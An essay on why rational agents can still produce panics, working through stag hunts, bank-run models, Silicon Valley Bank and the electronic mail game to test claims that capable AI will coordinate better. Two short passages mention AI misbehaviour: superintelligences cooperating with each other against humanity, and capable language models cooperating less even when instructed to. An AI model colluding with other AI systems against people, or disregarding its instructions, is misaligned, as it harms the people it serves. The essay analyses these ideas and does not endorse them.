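# Why perfectly rational agents can still produce panics, and what that means for AI safety assumptions

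## What a panic is, and the claim that smarter AI would prevent it

A panic occurs when the members of a group rush to protect themselves and all end up worse off than if everyone had held back, though none of them could gain by holding back alone. The standard example is the bank run. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it cannot repay every depositor on the same day. If enough of them ask at once, it can fail even though its loans are good. Economists apply similar reasoning to investors who pull out of a fund and to speculators who sell a currency.

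The everyday meaning of "panic" includes fear, but this definition does not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), in an interview about a study of AI and early withdrawals by investors, described financial stability as investors acting on actual economic conditions, "not out of fear or panic". That contrast leaves out an investor who is calm, knows that the economy is strong, and withdraws anyway because she expects the others to.

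In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each is), given its beliefs. It also updates those beliefs correctly when evidence comes in. The payoff can be anything the agent values, including other people's welfare. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies much the same standard to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The standard is demanding, but it applies to one agent's reasoning and doesn't guarantee that a group of such agents will do well.

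### Stay or leave

Suppose Ann and Ben have each put money into a joint venture. Each must decide whether to stay or leave without seeing what the other does. If both stay, each gets 10. Whoever leaves gets 7 for certain, and whoever stays alone gets 0. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben stays | Ben leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Ann leaves** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

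Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only their own. Both staying is an equilibrium because if Ann alone left, she would drop from 10 to 7. Both leaving is also an equilibrium because if Ann alone stayed, she would drop from 7 to 0. The second outcome meets the full definition of a panic, since each player gets 7 when each could have had 10, and neither can fix this by staying alone.

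Ann's best choice depends on the probability *p* that she gives to Ben staying. Staying is worth 10*p* to her on average, and leaving is worth 7, so she does at least as well by staying only if *p* is 0.7 or more. If she is 60% confident that Ben will stay, staying is worth 6 on average, so it is rational for her to leave even though she thinks he will probably stay.

Game theorists call both staying payoff-dominant because it gives everyone the highest payoff. They call both leaving risk-dominant because leaving is the safer bet for someone unsure what the other will do. A simple check is to assume Ben is equally likely to stay or leave, which makes staying worth 5 on average and leaving worth 7.

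The larger the group, the harder it is to be confident that everyone will stay. Suppose ten people play, and a player who stays gets 10 only if all ten stay. A player who thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of staying puts the chance that all nine stay at only about 39%, so she leaves. To stay, she would need to be about 96% sure of each of them.

This happens because of strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive to each agent as more of the others take it. Each departure therefore gives those who remain more reason to leave. Small changes to the payoff table can remove this property or make it irrelevant, which creates a different kind of problem. If the venture is failing, so that both staying pays only 5 each, Ann and Ben each do best by leaving whatever the other does, and it is not a collective mistake if both leave. If instead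 leaving while the other stays paid 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by leaving whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stayed. Ann would then leave even if she were certain that Ben would stay, whereas in the original game that certainty would be enough to make her stay.

Ben faces the same table, so he will stay only if he is at least 70% sure that she will. To judge whether he will stay, she has to guess how confident he is in her, and his confidence depends on his guess about how confident she is in him. A higher-order belief is a belief about what others believe, or about what they believe that others believe, and so on. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

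Even if the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge, this does not determine whether the players stay or leave. Ann can reason that Ben will leave because he expects her to leave, which he expects because he thinks she expects him to leave, and so on, without ever reaching a step at which somebody acts irrationally. The same chain is equally consistent with "stay" in place of "leave", so an agent that can follow it for a thousand steps is no better off than one that stops after two. Common knowledge that both *will* stay would settle the matter, but it does not follow from the payoffs and the players' rationality.

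Economists call it a coordination failure when agents end up in a worse equilibrium, or in none, although a better equilibrium exists. They end up in none if, for example, Ann stays, wrongly confident that Ben will too, and Ben leaves. Clifton takes such mismatched choices seriously because rational agents need not be in equilibrium. He thinks agents are unlikely to coordinate on the inefficient equilibrium, such as both hunting hare, though he grants that accurate beliefs and maximising expected utility do not rule it out. The numbers above give some reason to think this more likely than he does. When the safe option yields 7 and the good one requires 70% confidence, it would not be surprising if both left.

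### The claim and its three versions

The cases test the claim that more capable AI systems will make situations with many agents safer. The strongest version of this claim starts from the premise that an outcome is pure waste if everyone involved would swap it for another available one. A sufficiently intelligent agent will notice the waste and find a way to avoid it, so as AI systems grow more capable and take over decisions from people, panics should become rare and eventually disappear. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, states the general idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*: "Better cognitive capabilities also means better coordination, better governance, and better safeguards."

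By contrast, according to *Collective Action Problems*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, intelligent agents can act rationally in their own interest and together produce outcomes that none of them wants, so making each AI system reliable is not enough. Splitting the optimistic claim by its reasons for expecting fewer panics helps show where the two sides disagree.

The emotion version of the claim is that panics come from emotion or error, and rational AI has neither. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), opens with a similar claim: "Human irrationality is a key driver of the build-up of financial vulnerabilities". It then considers two hypotheses: markets could become more stable if AI is fundamentally algorithmic and its decisions replace human intuition, or less stable if language models have absorbed human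 biases from their training text. In the paper's experiments, the models followed the crowd less than human professionals had, which gives some support to the first hypothesis.

They hold a more careful version of the claim, though. They distinguish following the crowd out of bias from following it because it is profitable, and hold that either can destabilise a market. In their words, "actions that optimize individual utility can simultaneously undermine market efficiency and stability". They also call a trader "rational" if she acts on her own private information, whether or not that earns the most, which is not what the word means in game theory. A finding that AI is more rational in their sense does not show that it would stay at 60% confidence, and by the arithmetic above a payoff-maximiser would not.

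The **reasoning version** of the claim is that better information and deeper thought would prevent panics. In 2023, someone on the forum LessWrong asked, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* Adele Lopez answered that sufficiently intelligent AIs will "recognize that coordination gets them more of what they want" and will be intelligent enough to overcome the obstacles to it. Recognising this isn't enough to prevent a panic in the stay-or-leave game, since Ann can already see from the table that both staying pays more. The argument therefore depends on what the obstacles are and whether intelligence can overcome them.

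Sometimes the obstacle is missing information. If Ann doubts Ben only because he might have heard bad news about the venture, showing them both the accounts could end the doubt. But this information only makes a good equilibrium possible, and Ann and Ben may still not reach it. Clifton makes the same point about conflict between AGIs. Removing uncertainty about how willing each side is to fight makes peaceful equilibria possible, but the agents can still fail to coordinate on one.

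A more ambitious defence challenges the definition of rationality. The defender says an agent reasons badly if its way of reasoning predictably leaves it with 7 when it could have had 10. But Ann, at 60% confidence, would predictably do worse by staying. She and Ben each lose 3 because of their combined choices, and she controls only her own. The defence succeeds if Ann and Ben are exact copies who receive the same inputs and know it. They will then choose alike, which rules out the two cells of the table where their choices differ and leaves a choice between 10 and 7. Logical decision theory, which Lopez mentions as one way past the obstacles, builds on this idea with the rule that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what every instance of the same reasoning will do.

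How far that extends beyond exact copies is unclear. The person who asked the question on LessWrong doubted that cooperation is trivial even with a near-copy of oneself. Thinking alike can also hurt. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examines a shared resource that works well only if not too many agents use it at once. In that problem, agents that reason alike from the same history tend to crowd in together. This is the reverse of a stag hunt, because each agent wants to do what the others are not doing. In a stag hunt, similarity at least prevents mismatches, but two agents that think alike can still both decide to abandon the hunt.

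**The commitment version** holds that capable agents will never have to guess what others will do, because they will be able to talk, bind themselves and inspect each other. It seems the strongest of the three versions and has the most detailed advocates. Krier calls AI agents "a built-in coordination device" because they can make their actions depend on shared signals and contracts instead of guessing each other's moves. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, foresees agents that negotiate and verify cheaply on people's behalf. Clifton suggests that an AGI might let its counterpart examine a copy of it until the counterpart is satisfied about its commitments, or that two AGIs might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

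A contract changes the stay-or-leave game. Suppose Ann and Ben each agree to forfeit 3 if they leave. Leaving then pays 4, and 40% confidence that the other will stay is enough to make staying worthwhile. With a forfeit above 7, staying is better whatever the other does, and the panic is no longer an equilibrium. The contract makes their promises binding without making either of them smarter. But someone has to enforce it (Krier keeps the state and its courts for this), and the forfeit still applies if the venture is failing and they would do well to leave. Talk alone is weaker, since a player who means to leave loses nothing by promising to stay.

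Some people also doubt that inspection would work. The questioner on LessWrong compared AIs reading one another's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. The scans would contain the data, but nobody could yet use them to tell what a person will decide. Clifton adds that the ability to start a destructive conflict might arrive well before the ability to inspect and commit. Even if commitments were perfectly credible, agents would still make some of them before knowing what others had committed to.

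Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, accepts something very like the commitment version: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He lists it among the reasons to expect catastrophe, because he thinks the superintelligences would cooperate with each other and not with humanity. If he is right, the cooperation that might keep AI agents from ever panicking might also leave people worse off.

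### What would refute a version

Each version of the claim could be about every panic or only most of them. The emotion version faces a counterexample if it is about every panic. Two players who each expect the other to leave will both leave, without fear or miscalculation, and their expectations will turn out to be correct. This game doesn't refute the claim that emotion causes most panics, because it shows that a calm panic is possible but not how common one is. Refuting that claim would take evidence that agents with little emotion or error run about as often as people do in the same circumstances.

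A good counterexample to the reasoning version would give agents more information or more steps of reasoning and show that they still panic. The commitment version is usually tested unfairly. Its advocates assume that agents can make binding contracts and inspect each other, so language models that fail to coordinate when they can only exchange messages, or can't communicate at all, don't count against it. Agents that had those tools and still panicked would count against it.

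The claim that rationality is not enough to prevent panics is much weaker than the claim that it makes them worse, but people often present evidence for the first as evidence for the second. One case of rational agents in a panic establishes the weaker claim. Establishing the stronger one requires holding the game fixed, making the agents more rational, and finding that panics become more frequent or more harmful. In the stay-or-leave game, better reasoning can hurt or help. Two people who habitually stay get 10 each, while two who calculate, and are each 60% sure the other will stay, both leave with 7. But two people who leave at any rumour get 7 each, while two who calculate, and are each 80% sure the other will stay, would both stay and get 10. The effect of better reasoning depends on what it replaces and on how much the agents already trust each other.

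A model can improve at mathematics or programming without becoming more rational in the game theorist's sense or giving more weight to the group's interests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable language models sometimes cooperated less, even when they were instructed to cooperate and lost nothing by helping. An agent rationally pursuing its assigned goal would help if doing so served that goal and it had nothing to lose. The result is therefore relevant to whether more capable models will be safer together, but has little bearing on whether perfectly rational ones would be.

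## A sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to

The payoffs in Ann and Ben's venture made a panic possible. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why people would knowingly set up an institution with such payoffs. In its model, a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, even when its investments carry no risk.

### Why a bank promises more cash than it has

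People with savings often don't know when they will need the money. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example of 100 people who each have 1 unit to invest. The investment returns 2 if they hold it for two periods, but only 1 if they sell it after the first. At that point, 25 of them will learn that they need cash immediately, and the other 75 can wait. They all know these proportions in advance, but not which group they will be in.

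If they all invest alone, the 25 get 1 each and the 75 get 2. Ordinary insurance can't reduce this gap, because an insurer has no way to check who really needs cash. A bank avoids the problem by letting people choose when to withdraw. It invests all 100 units, offers 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after the first period, and divides what is left at the end among those who waited. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 units to pay them. The remaining 68 grow to 136, which is 1.813 for each of the other 75.

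A depositor gets 1.68 on average this way, less than the 1.75 she would average investing alone, but she does much better if she needs the money early. Diamond assumes that she values an amount *c* at 1 − 1/*c*, so each extra unit matters less to her than the last. On that scale, the deposit is worth 0.391 to her and investing alone is worth 0.375. The bank serves such depositors best by making the later payment √2 times the earlier one, which gives the payments of 1.28 and 1.813.

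All 100 depositors have the right to claim 1.28 on the same day, for a total of 128, but the bank's assets would fetch only 100. A bank that promised just 1 could always pay, but its depositors would do no better than if they invested alone. Diamond and Dybvig show that any simple deposit payable on demand leaves the bank open to a run if it provides the protection people want.

### One bank, two equilibria

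The depositors decide simultaneously whether to withdraw. The 25 who need cash always withdraw. The best choice for the others depends on the total number of withdrawals, *n*, because each person who waits gets 2(100 − 1.28*n*)/(100 − *n*), or nothing if the money runs out.

| Withdrawals | Payment for withdrawing | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.813 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 1.440 |
| 56 | 1.28 | 1.287 |
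| 57 | 1.28 | 1.258 |
| 75 | 1.28 | 0.320 |
| 99 | 1.28 for the first 78 in line | 0 |

Waiting yields less than withdrawing once more than 56 depositors withdraw, which happens if 32 of the 75 who could wait join the 25 who can't. If the 75 all expect only those 25 to withdraw, they all wait, and their expectation comes true. If they expect everyone to withdraw, they also expect the bank to run out of money, because its 100 covers only 78 payments of 1.28 and leaves almost nothing for anyone else. A depositor who joins the run then has a 78% chance of getting 1.28, while one who waits gets zero, so they all withdraw and that expectation comes true as well.

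In the good equilibrium the 100 units turn into 168, and in the run they stay at 100. The missing 68 would have come from sound investments. Before the line forms, every depositor is worse off than in the good equilibrium, including those who needed cash anyway, because a certain 1.28 has become a 78% chance of 1.28. They are also worse off than if the bank had never existed, because each could have had at least 1 for certain by investing alone. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that people will still use such a bank if they think a run is unlikely enough.

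No depositor in the run has made a mistake. Each knows what the investments return, how many people need cash and what the bank has promised, and each correctly predicts that all the others will withdraw. Like Ann and Ben's game, the model counts against the emotion version of the claim. It is also hard to square with the reasoning version, because these depositors already know everything they could learn from the bank's accounts, whereas seeing the venture's accounts might have calmed Ann and Ben.

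Something still has to change what depositors expect, and a small doubt isn't enough. A depositor who expects 27 withdrawals will wait just as she would if she expected 25. Diamond argues that the trigger has to be something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. It could be a newspaper story that many of them know to be false, because they can still expect the others to act on it. He adds that a large lobby is useful to a bank because passers-by might mistake a line in the street for a run.

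The 1930 run on the Bank of United States may have started this way. *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions* (Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan, 2012) recounts that the *New York Times* traced the run to a false rumour spread by a merchant, who claimed the bank had refused to sell his shares in it. The paper adds that nobody will ever know whether depositors believed the merchant or only expected other depositors to believe him.

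### Closing the window or guaranteeing the money

The bank in the example can prevent a run by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people who come and then stop until the investments mature. Economists call this policy suspension of convertibility. However many people try to withdraw, 68 units stay invested, and anyone who waits gets 1.813. Each of the 75 therefore does better by waiting, whatever she expects the others to do, so the bank never has to turn anyone away.

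Suspending withdrawals works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If it stops after paying 25 people and 40 need their money, 15 of them go without. A higher limit covers more people, but a limit above 56 no longer prevents a run. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the number who need cash is unpredictable, no contract that pays people in order of arrival can share the risk as well as possible. Depositors must also believe that the bank will suspend in time. Narayanan (2026) reports in *Lecture 3* that American banks suspended eight times between 1814 and 1907, and adds that a badly managed bank can use suspension to avoid its depositors' judgement.

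Deposit insurance is a promise, usually from the government, that depositors will get what the bank owes them however many withdraw. It removes the reason to run, while people who need cash can still withdraw it. If the number who need cash is known, the government never has to pay. The promise is believable because a government can raise taxes afterwards, even from people who withdrew early. A private insurer would have to hold reserves, and could itself face a run.

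The main drawback of deposit insurance is that insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money, so its managers can take more risk. This problem doesn't arise in the original model, where the investments are riskless, but Diamond and Dybvig expected that insurance would need to be paired with regulation. Narayanan cites later work by Dávila and Goldstein, which finds that unlimited insurance is not the best policy because the protection against runs has to be weighed against the added risk-taking. Deposit insurance spread anyway. The Cato Institute counts 20 countries with explicit national schemes when the 1983 paper appeared and 87 two decades later, and gives the paper some of the credit.

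Both remedies change the payoffs, as the forfeit in Ann and Ben's contract does, and so support the commitment version of the claim. But here the bank or the government makes the commitment, so the depositors don't have to negotiate one among themselves.

### Wouldn't rational depositors choose the better equilibrium?

Every depositor prefers the equilibrium without a run, but none can secure it alone, because each of them, like Ann, controls only her own choice. Suppose a depositor who can wait has no idea how many of the other 74 who can wait will do so, and treats every number as equally likely. Withdrawing is then worth about 1.2 to her on average, and waiting about 0.9. To choose waiting, she needs some reason to think that most of the others will wait too.

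Game theorists have proposed rules for predicting which equilibrium players will reach. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large!*, applied seven of them to a simplified bank-run game. Only payoff-dominance favoured waiting in every version they considered, while risk-dominance favoured the run throughout. The objection therefore assumes a particular rule that doesn't follow from the players' rationality.

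Arifovic and colleagues also had 1,246 people play the game, in groups of 10 or of 78 to 90. Each group played 50 paid rounds without communicating, and everyone could see how many had withdrawn in earlier rounds. Each player earned 2 in a round if everyone waited and 1 if everyone withdrew. In the riskier version, the bank promised 1.54 for withdrawing, and waiting became the worse choice once more than 30% withdrew. In the safer version, it promised 1.33, and that threshold was 50%.

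In the safer version, all ten groups settled on waiting, including the four large ones. This is evidence for the objection, since risk-dominance predicted runs there too. In the riskier version, all eight large groups ended in a run and earned half what they could have. Of the twelve small groups, five ended in a run, five settled on waiting, and two followed random public announcements that forecast many or few withdrawals.

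None of the seven rules predicts a difference between groups of 10 players and groups of 80. Players in large groups were not significantly more likely to withdraw at the start. In one set of riskier games, 31% of players in large groups withdrew in the first paid round, against 23% in small ones, but the averages over all the paid rounds were 87% and 39%. The most likely explanation is that players in a large group find it harder to be sure the others will wait, and one person who waits does little to persuade the rest.

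In *Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes*, Belotti, Campioni and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern at a smaller scale. They assigned 132 participants to banks of five, seven or ten and reshuffled them every round. Everyone got 150 if all stayed and 98 if all withdrew, and the tipping point was about 35%. Roughly 40% withdrew at first in banks of every size. The rate stayed about there in the banks of five, but in the larger ones it climbed until almost everyone was withdrawing. Some participants kept their money in even when the previous round suggested they should leave, apparently to coax the others back, but in the larger banks they gradually gave up.

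Chakravarty and colleagues examined whether a run can spread between banks. In each of their 12 sessions, 20 students played 30 rounds as depositors of two banks, ten at each. Five depositors at each bank needed their money early, and the rest could wait. Depositors at the second bank saw how many people had withdrawn from the first before deciding whether to withdraw themselves. In half of the sessions the two banks' reserves were independent, so withdrawals at the first carried no information about the strength of the second.

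They had an effect anyway. When only five people had withdrawn from the first bank, 34% of the depositors at the second bank who could wait withdrew early. When all ten had withdrawn, 71% did. In these sessions, a rise in withdrawals at the first bank increased withdrawals at the second, but a fall did not significantly reduce them. Some of the students may have mistaken the other bank's troubles for news about their own. But a student who understood the set-up perfectly, and suspected that the others did not, would also have had reason to withdraw.

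### A model that gives no date

The economist Gary Gorton objected that a theory in which arbitrary events can set off runs is "empirically vacuous and untestable" (quoted in Narayanan). Such a theory cannot predict when runs will occur or which banks are in danger. Gorton also found that runs in American history consistently followed a worsening of fundamentals, meaning the banks' underlying strength apart from what anyone believed about them.

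The experiments partly support him. None of the large groups that Arifovic and colleagues studied settled into following the random announcements, although the researchers had trained them to. In the contagion experiment, depositors at the first bank could see the reserves. Those who could wait withdrew early 71% to 73% of the time when the bank's investments would fetch little in a quick sale, but only 12% to 17% of the time when they would fetch a lot. In both conditions it was an equilibrium for all of them to wait, so the original theory doesn't explain the difference.

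Later theorists filled the gap by giving each depositor slightly different private information, which determines the point at which a run begins. The objection matters less when the model is used to test whether rationality can prevent runs, because one consistent example is enough to show that rational depositors can still run.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after one of the fastest runs on record. Unlike the bank in the model, it was not sound. It held securities that had lost market value as interest rates rose. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities and sought new capital. According to a Senate Banking Committee document, a review by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called the failure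 "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank". Depositors withdrew $40 billion the day after the announcement, according to the same document. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning, when another $100 billion in withdrawal requests was expected.

The $1.8 billion was already lost, but the losses on the securities the bank still held depended partly on what depositors did next. A bond that has fallen in price because interest rates rose still pays in full if its owner holds it to maturity, so a bank whose depositors stay can avoid selling at the low price. It may still lose money more slowly, if the bond earns less than the bank must pay to keep its deposits. Each large withdrawal made a forced sale more likely, much as in Diamond's example, where the bank has to sell for 1 what would have returned 2.

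Insurance did little to slow the run, because it stopped at $250,000 per depositor and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. An uninsured company had good reason to leave if it thought the bank was already insolvent, or if it thought the bank would survive if others stayed but expected them to go. Withdrawals made for either reason look the same from outside, so nobody can say how much of the $40 billion was self-fulfilling. At least some of it very likely was, because the withdrawals and pending requests came to more than 70 times the announced loss.

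Evidence from other banks supports this. Narayanan cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that depositors withdrew more after bad results at banks with a larger mismatch between assets that are hard to sell and deposits payable on demand. The effect was in uninsured deposits. If depositors were reacting only to the losses, the mismatch should not have mattered.

How depositors learned that others were leaving is still disputed. In a summary of their paper *Social media as a bank run catalyst*, Cookson and Schiller report that tweets with the bank's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 March, about two and a half hours before the wider public discussion began, and argue that these tweets helped fuel the run. A review that the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consultancy Starling reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026. According to Once, an analysis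 for that review found no evidence that social media started or sped up the run. It found that 96% of the related activity came after the failure had become inevitable.

The 96% figure is not conclusive, because a few early messages among large depositors could have mattered more than many later ones. The Federal Reserve has not released the full review, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes its preliminary findings as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. But the run could have happened without Twitter. Diamond noted in 2007 that drawing deposits from varied sources protects a bank only if the depositors don't all watch the same news. Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were concentrated among companies backed by venture capital, which could easily learn of the trouble at the same time and assume that the others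 had too.

Officials then guaranteed the deposits above the $250,000 limit as well. If depositors had been sure of this a week earlier, few would have had a reason to run. But a bank that can count on such a guarantee also has less reason to avoid the risks that Silicon Valley Bank took.

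## Two players whose messages never make a plan certain

Ann and Ben cannot talk before they choose, and neither can the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Letting them talk might not be enough, because a player who means to leave can promise to stay. Computer scientists have studied a case in which two players want exactly the same thing and never lie, and the only problem is that a message may fail to arrive.

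### Two generals and one messenger

Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, retells a story known as the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. On this night he gets through every time, and the puzzle is how long the generals need to agree on an attack.

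One general, North, sends the other, South, the message "attack at dawn". When it arrives, South knows the plan, but North doesn't know that he knows it, so she might not attack. South sends back a confirmation. When that arrives, North knows that South knows the plan, but South can't tell whether she received it, so he has to allow that she may still be in doubt. Each message that arrives adds only one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many, so the generals never reach it.

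Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that no other exchange of messages would do better. If there is no limit on how long a message may take, no number of delivered messages can make it common knowledge that any of them arrived. They also proved that generals who are guaranteed never to attack alone can attack only when the attack is common knowledge, so such generals never attack.

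A shorter argument also shows that no plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one did, and consider the last message it calls for. The sender can't tell whether it arrived, so she attacks either way. The recipient must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. So the plan would work just as well without that message. The same argument removes the message before it, and the one before that, until the generals attack without having exchanged any messages, which can't happen in the story.

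The theorem is about guarantees and involves no probabilities or payoffs. Halpern defends leaving them out, arguing that in real networks it is often very hard to estimate how likely a message is to get through. But few decisions require a guarantee. One might expect generals who would accept a 1% risk of attacking alone to exchange a message or two and then attack.

### The electronic mail game

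Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that generals who accept some risk can also fail to coordinate. He replaced the messenger with computers and gave each outcome a payoff. This section follows the slightly simpler version in Strzalecki (2014), *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*.

The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks a strong enemy loses 2 whatever the other general does, and a general who stands down always gets 0. The payoffs against a weak enemy are as follows, with North's payoff listed first.

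| | South attacks | South stands down |
|---|---|---|
| **North attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **North stands down** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, and standing down is like leaving in Ann and Ben's game. Attacking a weak enemy is worthwhile only if a general is at least two-thirds sure that the other will attack too.

Only North learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer automatically emails South's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, so the exchange runs to 100 messages on average. The generals can't influence the exchange. When it stops, each sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and then decides whether to attack.

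If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, both attacking would be an equilibrium. In this game, both generals stand down after any number of messages. The proof works upwards from the case in which there are none:

1. North sees that the enemy is strong. Her computer sends nothing, and she stands down.
2. South's computer has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong, which had a 50% chance, or it is weak and North's first message failed, which had a 0.5% chance. South is therefore 99% sure that the enemy is strong, and he stands down.
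3. North's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message failed, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the reply failed, which had a 0.99% chance. She therefore puts 1/1.99, or about 50.25%, on her own message having failed. If it did, South is in the position of step 2 and stands down. Even if he would otherwise be certain to attack, attacking is worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 to her, which is about −0.51. She stands down.
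4. South's computer has received one message and sent one confirmation, and nothing more has come. He puts 50.25% on his confirmation having failed. If it did, North is in the position of step 3 and stands down, so he does too.

The same calculation then applies to North after two messages, to South after two, and so on without end.

From step 3 onwards, the general who is deciding knows that the enemy is weak. After a hundred messages, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. A strong enemy remains possible only in what one general thinks the other might think the first one thinks, and so on for many levels, but that possibility still keeps both from attacking. Each forgoes a payoff of 1, and neither could gain by attacking alone, so the outcome meets the definition of a panic even though nobody rushes to act.

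The confirmations prevent a coordinated attack. Suppose the computers sent only North's first message. If the enemy were weak, North would be 99% sure that South had received it. If South attacks on receiving the message, attacking is worth 0.97 to North, and if North attacks on sending it, South does well to attack too. These strategies form an equilibrium in which the attack succeeds against a weak enemy 99% of the time. Both generals always standing down is another equilibrium. Endless confirmations give both generals more information but eliminate the equilibrium in which they attack. If they knew that the computers would stop after ten messages, whoever sent the tenth would be 99% sure that it had arrived, and they could agree in advance to attack at that point. They would succeed about 90% of the time.

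This result is a problem for the reasoning version of the claim, which implies that better information should prevent panics. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to larger groups and more realistic timing, and argues that it may still hold when players choose whether to communicate.

### Which action spreads

In step 3, North has at best a 49.75% chance of the gain and a 50.25% chance of the loss. She therefore stands down whenever the loss from attacking alone is at least as large as the gain from attacking together. If the loss were only 0.5, her expected payoff from attacking could be about 0.25, and the induction would stop there.

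How large the loss must be, relative to the gain, to prevent coordination depends on how the messages travel. In an exercise in Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), two spies report to a home base, which replies only when it has heard from both. The proof that the spies can't coordinate assumes a loss more than three times the gain, but a loss of only twice the gain can let them coordinate.

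When few messages fail, the induction can spread only the risk-dominant action. In the generals' game that action is standing down, but in other games it can be the good one. Suppose attacking a weak enemy alone still means a loss of 0.5, but a feeble enemy that either general could beat alone replaces the strong one. North's computer still sends a message only if the enemy is weak, not feeble. If South hears nothing, he is almost sure that the enemy is feeble, so he attacks. If North has sent one message and received no reply, she thinks there is a 50.25% chance that South heard nothing and will attack. Attacking is then worth at least 0.25 to her, so she attacks too. The same reasoning applies to each higher number of messages, so attacking is always the only rational choice for both generals.

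### How far a remote belief can reach

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that this sensitivity extends far beyond the examples of emails and generals. Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are those a rational player could choose while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. Staying and leaving are both rationalizable for Ann.

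Suppose an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many possible states of belief. For any number of levels of belief, however large, there is another model in which that action is her only rational choice, even though her beliefs are almost identical up to that level and differ more substantially only beyond it. The action remains her only rational choice after further small changes to her beliefs.

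An observer might establish that Ann knows the venture is sound, that she knows Ben knows it, and so on for 50 levels. He still couldn't rule out that leaving was her only rational choice, or that staying was. For the same reason, he can't use a rule such as payoff-dominance or risk-dominance to narrow down what players will do unless he makes assumptions about their beliefs that he can't check.

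Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with an email game in which half of all messages fail. A player whose message goes unanswered puts a probability of two-thirds, rather than just over half, on its having failed. Attacking together yields 0.4 and attacking alone yields −0.6, so a player needs to be 60% sure that the other will attack. Neither player attacks if the remote possibility is that attacking is never the better choice, while both attack if it is that attacking is always better, even though attacking is not risk-dominant. The two-thirds weight is enough for either action to spread from one message count to the next.

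The theorem assumes that every action would be the best choice under some conceivable payoffs, whatever the others did. Penta (2013) argues that this is a needlessly demanding test in many settings because it drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. The assumption doesn't seem far-fetched for depositors. Whatever the others did, withdrawing would be best if the bank were hopelessly insolvent, and staying would be best if deposits were fully guaranteed and earned good interest.

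A more serious limitation is the theorem's definition of a nearby model. In the email games, the situation the players end up in had only a 50% chance at the outset. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Kajii and Morris reached a different conclusion when they required that chance to be close to 1. Under that requirement, remote doubts could select standing down in this game, but not attacking. The theorem is therefore most troubling when nobody knows how the players formed their beliefs.

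### Near-certainty that is good enough

Coordination requires less than common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a weaker condition called common *p*-belief, which doesn't require anyone to be certain at any level. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

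The generals, by contrast, are certain for many levels, and then their confidence drops sharply. An unanswered message has a 49.75% chance of having arrived, so the enemy's weakness never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 49.75%, and an attack requires two-thirds. If the computers sent only the first message, its arrival would make the enemy's weakness common *p*-belief for *p* = 99%.

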